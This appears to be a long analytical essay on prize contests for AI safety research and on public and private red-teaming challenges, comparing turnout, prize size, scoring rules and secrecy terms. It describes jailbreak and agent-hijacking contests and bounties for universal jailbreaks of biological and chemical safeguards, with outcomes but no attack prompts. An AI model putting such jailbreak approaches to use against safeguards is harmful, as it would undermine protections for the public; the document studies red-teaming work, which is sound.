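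One winner of a retroactive prize, writing under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, suggested that ARC move a quarter of his award to Scott Viteri. His idea predated the contest, and he estimated that he would have been half as likely to think of it without an earlier comment by Viteri. Contests usually pay only the person who finishes an idea, which can discourage people from sharing half-formed ones.

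### Comparing the later contests

Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize had a goal that was easier to measure, which was to find tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. They submitted a set of test questions with plots of how models of different sizes had performed. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. People who entered the first of the contest's two rounds got results and reviewers' comments, and could then improve their entries for the second.

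*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports more than 80 entries and eleven third prizes. It mentions no higher awards, so the payout was probably about $55,000 from a fund of $250,000. The judges had made the money conditional on the strength and importance of the results, and they apparently kept to that. As the title indicates, performance on a task may fall as models grow and then recover in still larger ones, which the judges could not have foreseen.

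Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, launched its AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023 to find arguments that might change its mind about when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It received 135 entries and awarded six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, totaling $225,000. The judges said they didn't agree with everything in the winning essays and could easily imagine another panel choosing different ones. An entrant therefore couldn't be sure that another 50 hours of work would help.

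The foundation also gave $75,000, outside the contest, to the Forecasting Research Institute for a report on a 2022 forecasting tournament. It called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. So the work that best met the contest's aim came from people who had started it before the contest existed.

| Contest | Offered | Entries | Awards | Paid | Judges on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
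| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–18 | At least $35,000 over four rounds | About 99 | 17 | $60,000 | Far above expectations in round one |
| ELK, 2022 | $5,000 to $50,000 per proposal | 197 | 32 prizes, 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 | Surprisingly good, mostly familiar ideas |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | $250,000 | Over 80 | 11 third prizes | About $55,000 | Apparently none worth a higher prize |
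| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | $225,000 | 135 | 6 | $225,000 | Useful arguments, not all convincing |

The effect of prize money estimated from this table depends entirely on which rows one compares. The first round of the AI Alignment Prize offered $5,000 and got 40 entries, while the Inverse Scaling Prize offered 50 times as much and got about twice as many, which implies an elasticity of about 0.2. Comparing the fourth round with the Worldviews Contest gives about 0.8. Comparing the Worldviews Contest with the Inverse Scaling Prize gives a negative number, since the slightly larger fund drew far fewer entries.

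Entries also differed in kind between contests and could be blog posts, training strategies, datasets with experiments or long essays. The contests took place over almost six years in which interest in AI grew enormously, and ARC and Open Philanthropy were better known in the field than two people running a prize with no organisation behind it. Entries to the AI Alignment Prize fell by 73 per cent while the advertised money, the topic and the organisers stayed the same, so a difference of that size between two unrelated contests may have nothing to do with the prize money.

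The contests show that a few thousand dollars can sometimes attract dozens of entries, and that a quarter of a million dollars doesn't guarantee an entry the judges consider outstanding. There is no way to tell from these results how any one contest would have turned out with twice the money.

More recent contests don't fill the gap. ARC's 2026 estimation contest automatically scores repeated submissions, so its entry count isn't comparable with 197 written proposals. ARC Prize 2025, an abstract reasoning contest, is unconnected to the Alignment Research Center and isn't about safety. It drew 1,455 teams, about as many as the year before, while submissions to its separate paper track rose from 47 to 90. Turnout was therefore a poor guide to how much written research people produced, even within one repeated contest.

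### Who judges, and how the money falls

The standing of the judges may matter to entrants as much as the size of the prize fund. Four researchers from the alignment community were to judge the AI Alignment Awards, which asked for work on goal misgeneralisation and corrigibility. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down.

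A machine-learning researcher liked the idea but thought the judging panel would look very odd to his colleagues. By his quick count, the four judges had one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference between them. He feared outsiders would conclude that a community with hundreds of thousands of dollars to spend couldn't find a single senior researcher willing to take its ideas seriously. Another researcher, who was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, agreed and added that the large sum and subjective criteria made the problem worse. He thought his own contest reduced the problem by using more precise criteria and a broader panel.

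The organisers replied that they had chosen judges who understood the two problems. One was first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralisation, and another was first author of a founding paper on corrigibility. They said they weren't mainly trying to attract established researchers, and that several machine-learning researchers had seen the plans and hadn't called them extremely strange. They also thought the problems were still too loosely defined for precise scoring. The first critic wasn't convinced. He guessed that more than 60 per cent of his lab would react as he had described, although he hadn't asked them.

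Neither side had data on who entered, but both could be right because they had different entrants in mind. A student who already reads alignment forums may value the approval of those four judges more than that of a famous professor. Someone who needs to impress a university department gains little from a prize the department has never heard of. The critics also feared that a large sum might put such people off by making the contest look like an attempt to buy credibility.

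Organisers can also lose people through the way they divide the money. The clearest complaint comes from an entrant to Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prizes, a contest outside AI safety that asked for ideas in global health and wellbeing. First prize was $25,000, three second prizes were $15,000 each, twenty honourable mentions got $500 each, and every good-faith entry got $200. The entrant and a colleague put in about 220 hours and won an honourable mention, so they earned roughly $2.30 an hour, not counting a third author's time. He reckoned that they could have written up their existing research in 20 hours and still earned the $200.

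The entrant proposed doubling the honourable mentions to $1,000 and taking $2,500 from each of the four top prizes, without raising Open Philanthropy's total spending. The contest's manager replied that the small awards were meant to let people send in good ideas without polishing them, and that the team would consider a smoother scale next time. The Baja California experiment gives some reason to doubt the proposal, because most entrants there also wanted several prizes, yet the single prize produced more original designs. But they worked for only a weekend, while this entrant was describing weeks of work. He also said that the deadline had been very useful to his team, that the main reward was learning that people valued the report, and that he would hardly ever enter such a contest in his free time.

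### Prizes of tens of millions of dollars

If people won't do serious research for a chance at $5,000, one response is to offer far more. In autumn 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities examined the idea of a prize of tens of millions of dollars or more, perhaps up to a billion, for solving an important open problem in alignment. The author, who had no experience with prizes and spent about 16 hours on the question, was mildly in favour, provided that somebody ran the contest exceptionally well.

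Rethink Priorities estimated how many hours of work an alignment prize would attract by comparing it with the Millennium Prizes, which offer money for solving seven famous problems in mathematics. It guessed that people had spent a million hours on one of the problems and multiplied by seven to get 7 million hours over about 20 years. In the middle scenario, an alignment prize would attract a fortieth as many hours, or 175,000. That would add between 5 and 6 per cent to all the AI safety work done up to 2022, which Rethink Priorities put at about 3.1 million hours. In an optimistic scenario, which it gave a 5 per cent chance, the prize would attract a quarter as many hours as the Millennium Prizes, or 1.75 million.

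| Prize | Cost per hour, middle scenario | Cost per hour, optimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | About $5,700 | About $570 |
| $100 million, same hours | About $570 | About $57 |
| $100 million, 80 per cent of the hours | About $710 | About $71 |

The weakest part is the comparison with mathematics. Many mathematicians would have worked on these problems without a prize, because solving one would establish their reputation. Oliver Zhang, who had experience with earlier safety prizes, made the related objection that the Millennium Prizes depend heavily on their prestige among academics, and the author conceded that this lowered the estimate. If nine-tenths of the 7 million hours would have happened anyway, the middle scenario shrinks to 17,500 hours, and a $100 million prize costs about $5,700 an hour.

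The table could also be wrong in the other direction, because it assumes that somebody wins. If the chance of that were one in ten, the expected cost of a $100 million prize would be $10 million, or $57 an hour in the middle scenario. Rethink Priorities was wary of this kind of saving because it thought a huge prize that paid out little could damage the reputation of a young field.

A funder could instead spend the $100 million on salaries. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, an illustrative figure, that pays for 500 years of full-time work. The prize does better only if it pays for a solution rather than effort, or if it attracts people whom no salary would. Rethink Priorities hoped it would attract such people, and thought leading mathematicians might stay interested after the contest ended. That hope is reasonable, but the ELK contest is a poor precedent because its proposals mostly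 converged on ideas ARC already had.

The estimate's author would also have been surprised if $1 billion brought in many more submissions than $100 million, which is an argument against very large prizes. If a prize one-tenth the size still attracts 80 per cent of the hours, the elasticity is only about 0.1, lower than the roughly 0.2 from Taskcn or from Google's overall results. On that assumption, a funder should keep cutting the prize until entries start to fall noticeably, but nobody knows at what amount that would happen. A large purse doesn't guarantee many entrants. The IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a four-year contest for socially useful applications of AI, had a $5 million purse and began with 148 teams in 2017, fewer than the number of ELK proposals, although a four-year project requires far more of a team.

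Money probably isn't the main obstacle. A prize this large needs a question that most alignment researchers consider important, that outsiders can work on, and whose solution everyone would recognise. Alignment had few such questions in 2022. The AI Alignment Awards organisers gave much the same reason for not using precise criteria. A badly chosen question could waste the time of very able people, or reward them for making AI systems more capable instead of safer. According to Zhang, people had been much more willing to take part in earlier safety prizes when the topic belonged to mainstream research, so he suggested waiting until a well-cited paper had stated the problem formally.

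Another adviser preferred several $10 million contests to one of $100 million, because theorists, experimenters, mathematicians and philosophers would each respond to different questions. Splitting the money would also limit the damage from a badly chosen question. If the organisers randomly assigned prizes of different sizes to comparable problems, they could measure how researchers respond to prize size before anyone commits a billion dollars.

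## Turnout and effort in public red-teaming challenges

ARC's ELK contest drew 197 proposals, which is a lot for a research prize. Public red-teaming challenges often draw hundreds or thousands of people, mainly because a first attempt takes minutes and participants usually learn right away whether it worked. Easy entry also makes turnout hard to interpret, since the total includes both people who tried twice and left and people who kept going for weeks.

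About 2,200 people took part in a challenge at DEF CON in Las Vegas in August 2023. According to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, nine AI companies provided models with their names hidden, and participants earned leaderboard points for each task they completed. Most were presumably at the convention anyway, so joining took little extra effort. The sponsors wanted a large turnout in itself. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that a company can't test at this scale with its own staff and needs people from different backgrounds.

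Participants chose their own tasks, and some chose ones related to concerns they already had. Carlos Moreno, a leader of an arts and culture nonprofit in Tulsa, feared that students would ask chatbots about history their teachers could no longer discuss freely. He asked a model about an early Oklahoma politician and got an answer that praised the man but left out his part in passing racist laws. A woman who worked for a nonprofit focused on child exploitation got a model to generate a nonexistent law on that subject. Others seem to have come for fun, including an 11-year-old who told CyberScoop he was "really proud" of having broken about seven models. A reporter picked these people, so their stories can't show how common each motive was.

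HackAPrompt, an online contest the same year, offered prizes worth $37,500. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries wrote more than 600,000 prompts for it. The cash awards listed in the paper total $16,500, or about $6 per participant, and first place paid $5,000 of that. Much of the remaining prize value was credit for sponsors' services. Four of the winners also became co-authors of the paper, which may have mattered more to some of them than the money.

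In spring 2025, participants in Gray Swan's Arena challenge had a month to attack 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces and similar settings (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week Arena contest later that year, in which people tried to hijack AI agents for a share of $40,000.

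The table compares these three contests with Gandalf, Lakera's free password game. The last column shows prize money per attempt, counting only cash prizes for HackAPrompt.

| Event | Prize fund | People | Attempts | Attempts per person | Prize money per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | $37,500, including $16,500 in cash | Over 2,800 | Over 600,000 | About 210 | 3 cents |
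| Arena, spring 2025 | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | About 900 | 10 cents |
| Arena, late 2025 | $40,000 | 464 | 271,588 | 585 | 15 cents |
| Gandalf, to July 2024 | None | Over 1 million | Over 40 million | About 40 | None |

From the first Arena contest to the second, the prize fund and the number of participants both fell by 77 per cent, which implies an elasticity of about 1. But HackAPrompt drew six times as many people as the second Arena contest for slightly less money. The contests also differed in length, difficulty and how they found entrants. HackAPrompt's organisers, for instance, had access to an online community of more than 20,000 people learning to write prompts. OpenAI's 2025 challenge on Kaggle had nearly three times as much prize money as Gray Swan's largest that year, but even a huge turnout would partly reflect how many data scientists already use Kaggle.

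### Unpaid players and the keenest few

Lakera paid only the cost of running Gandalf, which collected 40 million prompts and guesses. At the spring Arena's rate of 10 cents an attempt, these would have cost about $4 million. Tensor Trust's unpaid players wrote almost as many attacks as HackAPrompt's entrants. An organiser who needs many short attempts at an easy, amusing task probably doesn't need to offer a prize.

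It's much less clear that unpaid players would do skilled work for weeks. Participants in the two Arena contests made, on average, roughly 15 to 20 times as many attempts each as Gandalf players did. This doesn't establish that prize money makes people more persistent, because a low average is compatible with many Gandalf players having made hundreds of attempts. If one Gandalf player in a hundred made 600 attempts, those 10,000 people would account for only 15 per cent of the game's total and would outnumber participants in the late 2025 contest by more than 20 to one. The Arena also attracts people who have already decided to spend time on red-teaming. To show whether free games produce sustained effort, Lakera would need to report how many players kept returning after clearing the levels, or after failing the hardest one several times.

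Most people who enter contests with prizes also go unpaid. The $45,000 that Gray Swan split across all successful breaks in spring 2025 came to about $23 per participant. There were around 62,000 successes, and according to Croft only the first 15,000 counted, so each paid break probably earned closer to $1 than to the $5 in Gray Swan's example. The average participant had about 31 successes and would have earned well under the $100 minimum for a payout, though Gray Swan carried smaller sums over to later competitions. Many of the 2,000 participants must have entered for other reasons or hoped to do much better than average.

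Money could still matter a lot to the few people who produce most of the results. Dziemian and colleagues say that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the late 2025 contest, as the top hackers do on HackerOne. If the strongest 50 people came for the prizes and the other 414 for fun, removing the prizes would cut turnout by 11 per cent but might cut the number of breaks by more than half. Neither turnout figures nor the success of free games can rule this out.

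People will even pay to take part if the task looks like a bet. Stormrae (2026), a cryptocurrency company, reports that 14,959 people sent 64,526 prompts to an AI agent that controlled a pot of money. Stormrae put 70 per cent of what people spent on credits into the pot, and five winners took more than $28,000. Participants averaged about four prompts each, so most seem to have paid for only a few chances to win. The figures come from the company's publicity for its next game, so they deserve some caution.

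### Where people drop out

In September 2025 HackerOne and Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, ran a ten-day contest with 11 tasks. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that 504 people registered and 217 were active. About 98 per cent of active players finished the first task, and about 34 per cent finished the last.

The researchers, who work for the organisers, counted people as active only if they had solved at least one task, which makes the 98 per cent figure less impressive. Of everyone who registered, 42 per cent finished the first task and 15 per cent finished the last.

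| Stage | People | Share of those registered |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 504 | 100 per cent |
| Solved at least one task | 217 | 43 per cent |
| Opened the last task | 170 | 34 per cent |
| Solved at least ten tasks | 124 | 25 per cent |
| Solved the last task | 74 | 15 per cent |
| Solved all 11 tasks | 72 | 14 per cent |

Most people who dropped out did so before solving any task. Those who solved one tended to carry on, and the median active player solved 10 of the 11. The first success also came quickly, at a median of about 19 minutes after opening a task.

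Some of the early loss came from people who signed up and never started, though Bozdemir and colleagues take it as a sign that the tasks were moderately hard to get into. Players opened tasks 2,116 times and solved them 1,772 times, leaving 344 openings without a solution. At least 96 of those came from active players who failed the last task. That leaves at most 248 for the 287 people who solved nothing, so at least 39 of them never opened a task. The true number is probably much higher, since active players must have failed at other tasks too. A bigger prize might do little for someone who registered on a whim, and a reminder on the opening day would cost less.

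Skill seems to have limited success at the last task more than willingness did. All 124 people who had solved at least ten tasks tried it, and 73 succeeded. Of the 93 who had solved fewer, about half tried and only one succeeded. Paying the other half to try would probably have brought a lot of extra effort but hardly any extra solutions.

A minority also produced most of the solutions. The 72 people who solved all 11 tasks, 14 per cent of those who registered, produced 45 per cent of all solutions, and the 124 who solved at least ten produced 74 per cent. The best players ran out of tasks to solve, which kept these shares lower than they could have been.

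Cash prizes don't seem to prevent this kind of loss. The figures in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* imply that only 21 per cent of registered teams broke even one defence, despite the offer of cash and travel grants. Attacking other teams' defences may have been harder than the first task in the HackerOne event. In either case, an organiser who announces the number of registrations could be overstating the number of useful participants by a factor of two to five.

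### How scoring directs effort

Once people have entered a contest, they respond strongly to small differences in what the rules reward. HackAPrompt let participants attack any of three models. It doubled the score for successes against ChatGPT, which had seemed harder in trials, and set aside $2,000 for the best entry against FLAN-T5-XXL. ChatGPT received 49 per cent of the attempts in the contest's test area and FLAN-T5-XXL received 41 per cent. GPT-3 received only 10 per cent, although it was the default there and the organisers had expected it to be the most popular.

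Schulhoff and colleagues credit the bonus and the prize for drawing attempts to FLAN-T5-XXL, although some competitors also said the model was easier to attack on the early tasks. If the prize caused even half of the 228,000 attempts on it, each of those extra attempts cost less than 2 cents. Google's bug hunters also moved towards the services whose rewards Google had raised most. Redirecting people who are already taking part may be much cheaper than recruiting new ones.

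HackAPrompt's scores also fell slightly with entry length, because the organisers wanted short, robust prompts. Competitors solved nine of the ten tasks within the first few days, so after that much of the competition was over length, and entries got shorter as the deadline approached. Nobody solved the tenth task, which received fewer attempts than some of the others. Schulhoff and colleagues suspect that people became frustrated because they couldn't make gradual progress on it. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore a problem for organisers who want effort on the hardest targets.

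For *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) later ran a competition with 40 tasks, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They paid $200 for the shortest successful entry on each task, and anyone who found a shorter one took over that prize. The highest scorers also won ranked prizes of $8,000, $3,500, $1,500, $600, $400, $350 and $250.

Gray Swan's $300 speed bounties stopped motivating anyone once somebody had claimed them. Under the takeover rule, the prize stays available until the deadline, so the current holder has to keep improving their entry, and someone who joins in the final week can still win. However, much of this work goes into shortening attacks the organisers already have. Some people may also hold back a short entry until the last hours so rivals have no time to beat it.

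Nasr and colleagues argue that penalising length makes people keep trying new ideas. They compared participants with an automated search on 29 scenarios. For each scenario, at least one person succeeded, whereas the search succeeded on 69 per cent of them. Only three people tried all 29, even though a high total score could win $8,000. The best of the three succeeded on 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search. The crowd outperformed the search because different people succeeded on different scenarios. This supports Terwiesch and Xu's case for open entry, although the comparison favours the crowd, since many people attacked each scenario and the search had only one run.

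Gray Swan tried to spread effort in another way in its spring rules. Croft explains that a break counted only once for each combination of person, model and target, so repeating a success earned nothing. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, each person had up to 968 combinations to try. The rule encouraged people to attack more models and targets, but it didn't require them to find anything new each time. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, many successful attacks also worked on other models and targets with little change. People who found one good approach could raise their rank by reusing it, so the 62,000 successes must represent far fewer distinct faults.

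The same problem affects the late 2025 contest, because Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates. They found that the success rate of attempts against each model stayed roughly constant throughout the contest. Participants were still finding ways to score, though they might have been running out of new ideas. A developer who wants distinct faults would have to reward novelty, for example by paying less for each further success with a similar approach. Someone would have to judge similarity, and participants would probably dispute the decisions.

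Dziemian and colleagues also tried to keep effort from concentrating on one model. They gave every model a random false name, different for each participant, and listed the models alphabetically by those names, so the default was effectively random. Most models then drew between 130 and 160 people each. HackAPrompt's lopsided totals suggest that effort can concentrate when people know which model they are attacking and the rules reward attacks on some models more than others.

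Organisers can also reward speed. *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* (Dziemian, 2024) invited people to break as many of the models as they could as quickly as possible, for a share of $40,000 and priority consideration for jobs and internships at Gray Swan. A year later, Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*, a much smaller contest, offered four prizes of $250 for the entries that most impressed a panel, and promised that creativity and persistence would count for more than finishing first. A race suits a company that wants to know how quickly its model will be broken after release, but it disadvantages people with full-time jobs, because the easy bounties may be gone by the time they get home.

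### Paying for a documented flaw

Participants at DEF CON in 2023 earned points for getting individual bad answers from a model, and the judges didn't always agree on which answers were bad. One participant got a model to rate doctors as more valuable than people in other professions. CyberScoop reports that some judges thought the model was only describing the profession's value to society, while Rumman Chowdhury, an organiser who was also judging, considered the answer a failure. Even when a failure was clear, the developer learned little about how often it would happen, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

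The 2024 event at DEF CON required more of participants. CSET explains that they tested a single model and reported ways it departed from its model card, the document that describes what a model can do and how its safeguards should work. They had to show that a bad result was statistically likely, and a team of judges spent the weekend assessing each report by hand.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the grand prize for the best single submission. In his account for CSET, he says he started as he would with any new model, by trying to jailbreak it. He succeeded, wrote a report, added some statistics after advice from the judges, and earned his first bounty.

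On the second day the organisers added a higher tier for substantial flaws, which required hundreds of samples. Shea-Blymyer didn't understand how a flaw differed from the kind of fault he had already reported, so he asked an organiser. He concluded that he should attack the model card instead of the model. The card contained broad claims about the model's abilities but no indication of whether the model was suitable for legal advice. He found that the model readily gave such advice and described laws that didn't exist.

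Shea-Blymyer stopped at eight examples, partly because the model was slow to respond, and sent in a report. A judge replied that it had great potential and was close to earning a high-tier bounty, but that he needed 20 examples. He wrote the other 12, and describes his motivation at this point as "both monetary and interpersonal". The organisers then added a warning to the model card that the model might give professional advice by accident and couldn't replace a qualified person.

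The rules changed what he worked on. Under the 2023 scoring, he could have moved on after his first jailbreak and collected points for the next one. It's harder to tell what made him produce the last 12 examples, because the bounty and the encouragement arrived in the same message. A participant who received only an automatic notice that 12 examples were missing might have given up. He was also unusual because he worked in AI policy, and a win at DEF CON was useful to him and his employer whatever the prize.

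This kind of scoring gives the organisers a lot of work. The judges struggled with reports in Japanese and Korean, so the organisers began to require English, which excludes some of the people best placed to find faults in other languages. At the 2023 event, a doctoral student who finished in the top ten had found that models stated more falsehoods with confidence in German than in English. Automatic scoring, by contrast, made 1.8 million attempts possible in Gray Swan's spring challenge. A panel that spends 20 minutes on each report would need 1,000 hours for 3,000 reports, so an organiser who wants documented flaws is probably better off with fewer entrants.

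### Fewer people able and willing

Hacking experience used to be a surprisingly small advantage. A security researcher who had entered hacking contests for 20 years told CyberScoop in 2023 that he normally found them easy but had struggled with the chatbots. The best performer on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

By October 2026 this had changed, according to Gray Swan chief executive Matt Fredrikson, and fewer people were both able and willing to red-team the leading models. He told Kahn that membership of the Arena's chat channel hadn't fallen, but would have if the company hadn't worked hard to keep people engaged.

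Fredrikson has a commercial interest in this account. Gray Swan sells testing to AI companies, and Forbes reports that it uses the attacks people make on the Arena to train its own automated attacker and a product that blocks harmful outputs. The company therefore needs a steady supply of participants and benefits if customers believe skilled red-teamers are scarce and that Gray Swan has them. The fall from almost 2,000 participants to 464 during 2025 is consistent with his account, but the prize fund fell by the same proportion. A count of people who attempted the hardest tasks in each contest would be better evidence than the size of a chat channel.

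When Gray Swan relaunched the Arena that month, it added training certificates, a route into its paid testing work for top performers, and beginner tasks that stay open between major competitions. The beginner tasks make sense if the Arena, like the HackerOne event, loses people before their first success. Fredrikson told Kahn that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. The certificates are a signal to employers, and Gray Swan can give them some value by hiring people who hold them.

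The prospect of paid testing work may affect the most skilled participants most. Someone who sees the contest as an audition for regular work has reason to put in far more hours than the prizes would justify. Public contests could also produce less over time if Gray Swan keeps moving its best participants into private work under non-disclosure agreements.

The relaunch opened with the $300,000 challenge, which ran until 2 November 2026. Reflection AI, one of the sponsors, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), although OpenAI's Kaggle fund was bigger. Gray Swan doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

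The turnout figure will be informative once it is available, because the contest resembles the one in late 2025 unusually closely. Both ran for about three weeks on the same platform and asked people to hijack agents, but the new prize fund was 7.5 times as large. The earlier contest drew 464 participants, so the new one would draw about 700 if the elasticity of turnout with respect to the prize fund were 0.2, and about 3,500 if it were 1. Other changes could also affect turnout. Gray Swan redesigned the site and opened the beginner route at the same time, and it had run several similar contests in between, so some of any increase would come from people who already knew the format.

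## Company bounties that pay more but restrict entry and publicity

A red-teamer who does well on a public leaderboard can earn money, a reputation and a job interview with the same work. Participants in the private jailbreak bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic have to apply, and they gain little of that reputation because they must keep what they find secret. Both companies have at least doubled their top reward since the bounties began. These terms should appeal much more to people who mainly want money than to people who mainly want to become known.

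### OpenAI's biology bounty

In July 2025 OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer all ten of the company's questions on biological and chemical dangers. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several jailbreaks. OpenAI (2025) offered the same two prizes when it tested GPT-5 that autumn. In April 2026 the top reward for GPT-5.5 was still $25,000, but OpenAI had cut the questions to five and no longer listed the $10,000 prize. The task gets easier with fewer questions but harder with better safeguards, so winning $25,000 may have taken quite different amounts of work in the two years.

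On 9 July 2026 OpenAI made the bounty permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. The increase applied to the new GPT-5.6 and to GPT-5.5, which people could keep testing until 27 July, so for 18 days the same task on GPT-5.5 paid twice as much as before. OpenAI could compare work on GPT-5.5 in that period with work in the weeks before, although the approaching deadline and the arrival of a second model would make the comparison less reliable. It doesn't appear to have published any figures on applicants, hours or successes.

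The bounty's permanence may matter as much to entrants as the money. A person with a full-time job can take months to learn how the safeguards behave, which is a poor strategy in a contest that ends in July. But the bounty is still closed to most people, because applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI chooses whom to admit. When Google raised its rewards, part of the response came from a small group of productive newcomers. A vetted programme can benefit from such people only if they already have credentials to put on the application.

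### What secrecy takes away

Under OpenAI's April terms, the non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications, so participants can't publish a successful jailbreak, write a paper about it or show it to an employer. Anthropic lets participants say they were selected, which has some value as a signal because selection is competitive. But an employer can't tell from this whether a participant beat the safeguards or even tried to.

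A rough calculation suggests that private bounties with higher rewards suit people who already have a reputation. Suppose a lesser-known participant has a 2 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and public credit for it would be worth $40,000 to them in future pay. Secrecy costs them an expected $800. Doubling the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 adds only an expected $500, so they would still prefer the old reward with publicity. For an established researcher with the same chance who values the credit at $5,000, secrecy costs an expected $100, which the higher reward more than covers. Vetting also favours established researchers. OpenAI's $25,000 bounties already had the same kind of agreement, though, so the higher reward wasn't compensation for added secrecy.

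The confidentiality agreement has a less clear effect on people motivated by concern about harm. Someone who fears that a stranger will use a model to make a weapon can report the fault privately with a clear conscience, and may prefer to. But a tester who doubts that the company will act on the report could not warn anyone else. The agreement might therefore keep out people who distrust AI companies, who could be among the most motivated testers.

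Participants who must keep their work secret can still gain money, access to models and a private reputation with the company. Anthropic gives participants free use of a version of its latest model with the current safeguards in place. It started its May 2025 bounty with people from the previous year's programme and then moved participants on to the next one, and OpenAI told its GPT-5.5 applicants that they needn't apply again. Good work can thus lead to more work from the same company, as it can at Gray Swan.

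The terms also favor Anthropic. It may store, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them, but participants need permission to describe their own findings.

### The case for keeping jailbreaks secret

The safety argument for secrecy is fairly strong here, because a jailbreak that reliably extracts detailed help with biological weapons would be useful to the people the safeguards are meant to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain the non-disclosure agreement in its invitation, but NDTV reports that the company aims to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can exploit them. Publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed would defeat that aim.

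With ordinary software, a company can fix a flaw and then let the finder talk about it. With jailbreaks, there is no such clear point at which disclosure becomes safe. In rules that Bugcrowd hosted in 2024, OpenAI argued that model safety problems aren't separate bugs that a company can fix directly, and that addressing them often takes substantial research. If a fix for one jailbreak leaves similar ones working, describing the first could still help an attacker. This may be why Anthropic requires finders to keep even resolved jailbreaks confidential.

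The argument applies to only some of what the agreements cover. Knowing how many people took part, how many hours they worked and how many succeeded would do little to help an attacker. A company could also name successful participants without describing what they did. Anthropic has published such figures and named successful participants in this way.

### Anthropic's private bounty and public demonstration

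Anthropic tested Constitutional Classifiers, an experimental safety system, first with invited participants and then with the public. The system uses filters to screen what people ask a model and what it answers. In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered experienced jailbreakers early access and up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It restricted entry so that staff could give timely feedback, and planned to open the programme more widely later.

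According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people were active in the private test and nobody found a universal jailbreak. The company then put a revised version online from 3 to 10 February 2025 and invited anyone to attack it. The table compares the two tests, with averages calculated from the totals.

| | Private bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
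| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | Over 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Hours per person | About 16 | About 11 |
| Hours per day | About 50 | About 530 |
| Questions to answer | 10 | 8 |
| Top reward offered | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The public demonstration gathered work about ten times as fast. Invited participants put in more hours each, but they had two months to do it. The count of 339 may leave out many people, because a chart on the same page gives it as the number who passed the first question. If so, it excludes people who tried that question and failed, which would make the average hours per public participant look higher than they were.

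The results don't show that an open crowd finds jailbreaks better than a selected group. Anthropic changed the system between the tests because the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power. The public also had fewer questions to answer, and an automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer counted, so they could learn from each attempt without waiting for staff. They had more than 300,000 chats in 3,700 hours, or about 80 an hour.

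The effect of the money is also unclear. Anthropic launched the demonstration with no cash prize, then on 5 February offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight levels until the sixth day, and four participants did so in the last two days. The prize may have attracted more skilled participants or persuaded people to continue, but practice over the week could also explain the late successes. The number of hours participants spent each day would help separate these explanations, but Anthropic gave only the total.

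Anthropic paid more than it had promised, giving a further $25,000 in total to two of the four successful participants, who hadn't qualified for either prize. That brought the total to $55,000, or about $15 per hour of all participants' combined time. Although the questions concerned chemical weapons, Anthropic also published the winners' names and a short summary of the kinds of approach that had worked, evidently because it thought it could do so safely.

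Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the private test's all-or-nothing target. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps (Willison, 2025). Anthropic has since moved some way towards his view. Its current bounty pays up to $35,000, on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are, though it still asks for a jailbreak that works widely.

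### Complaints about pay and data

Some people objected to the demonstration because it began without a reward. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all* quotes a Twitter user who accused Anthropic of getting the community to work for free so it could profit from closed models. Lakera's unpaid players also supply it with useful data, but people may accept unpaid work more readily when it feels like a game than when a large company asks for help with its product. Anthropic announced its prizes two days after the launch, but nothing on record links the decision to the complaints.

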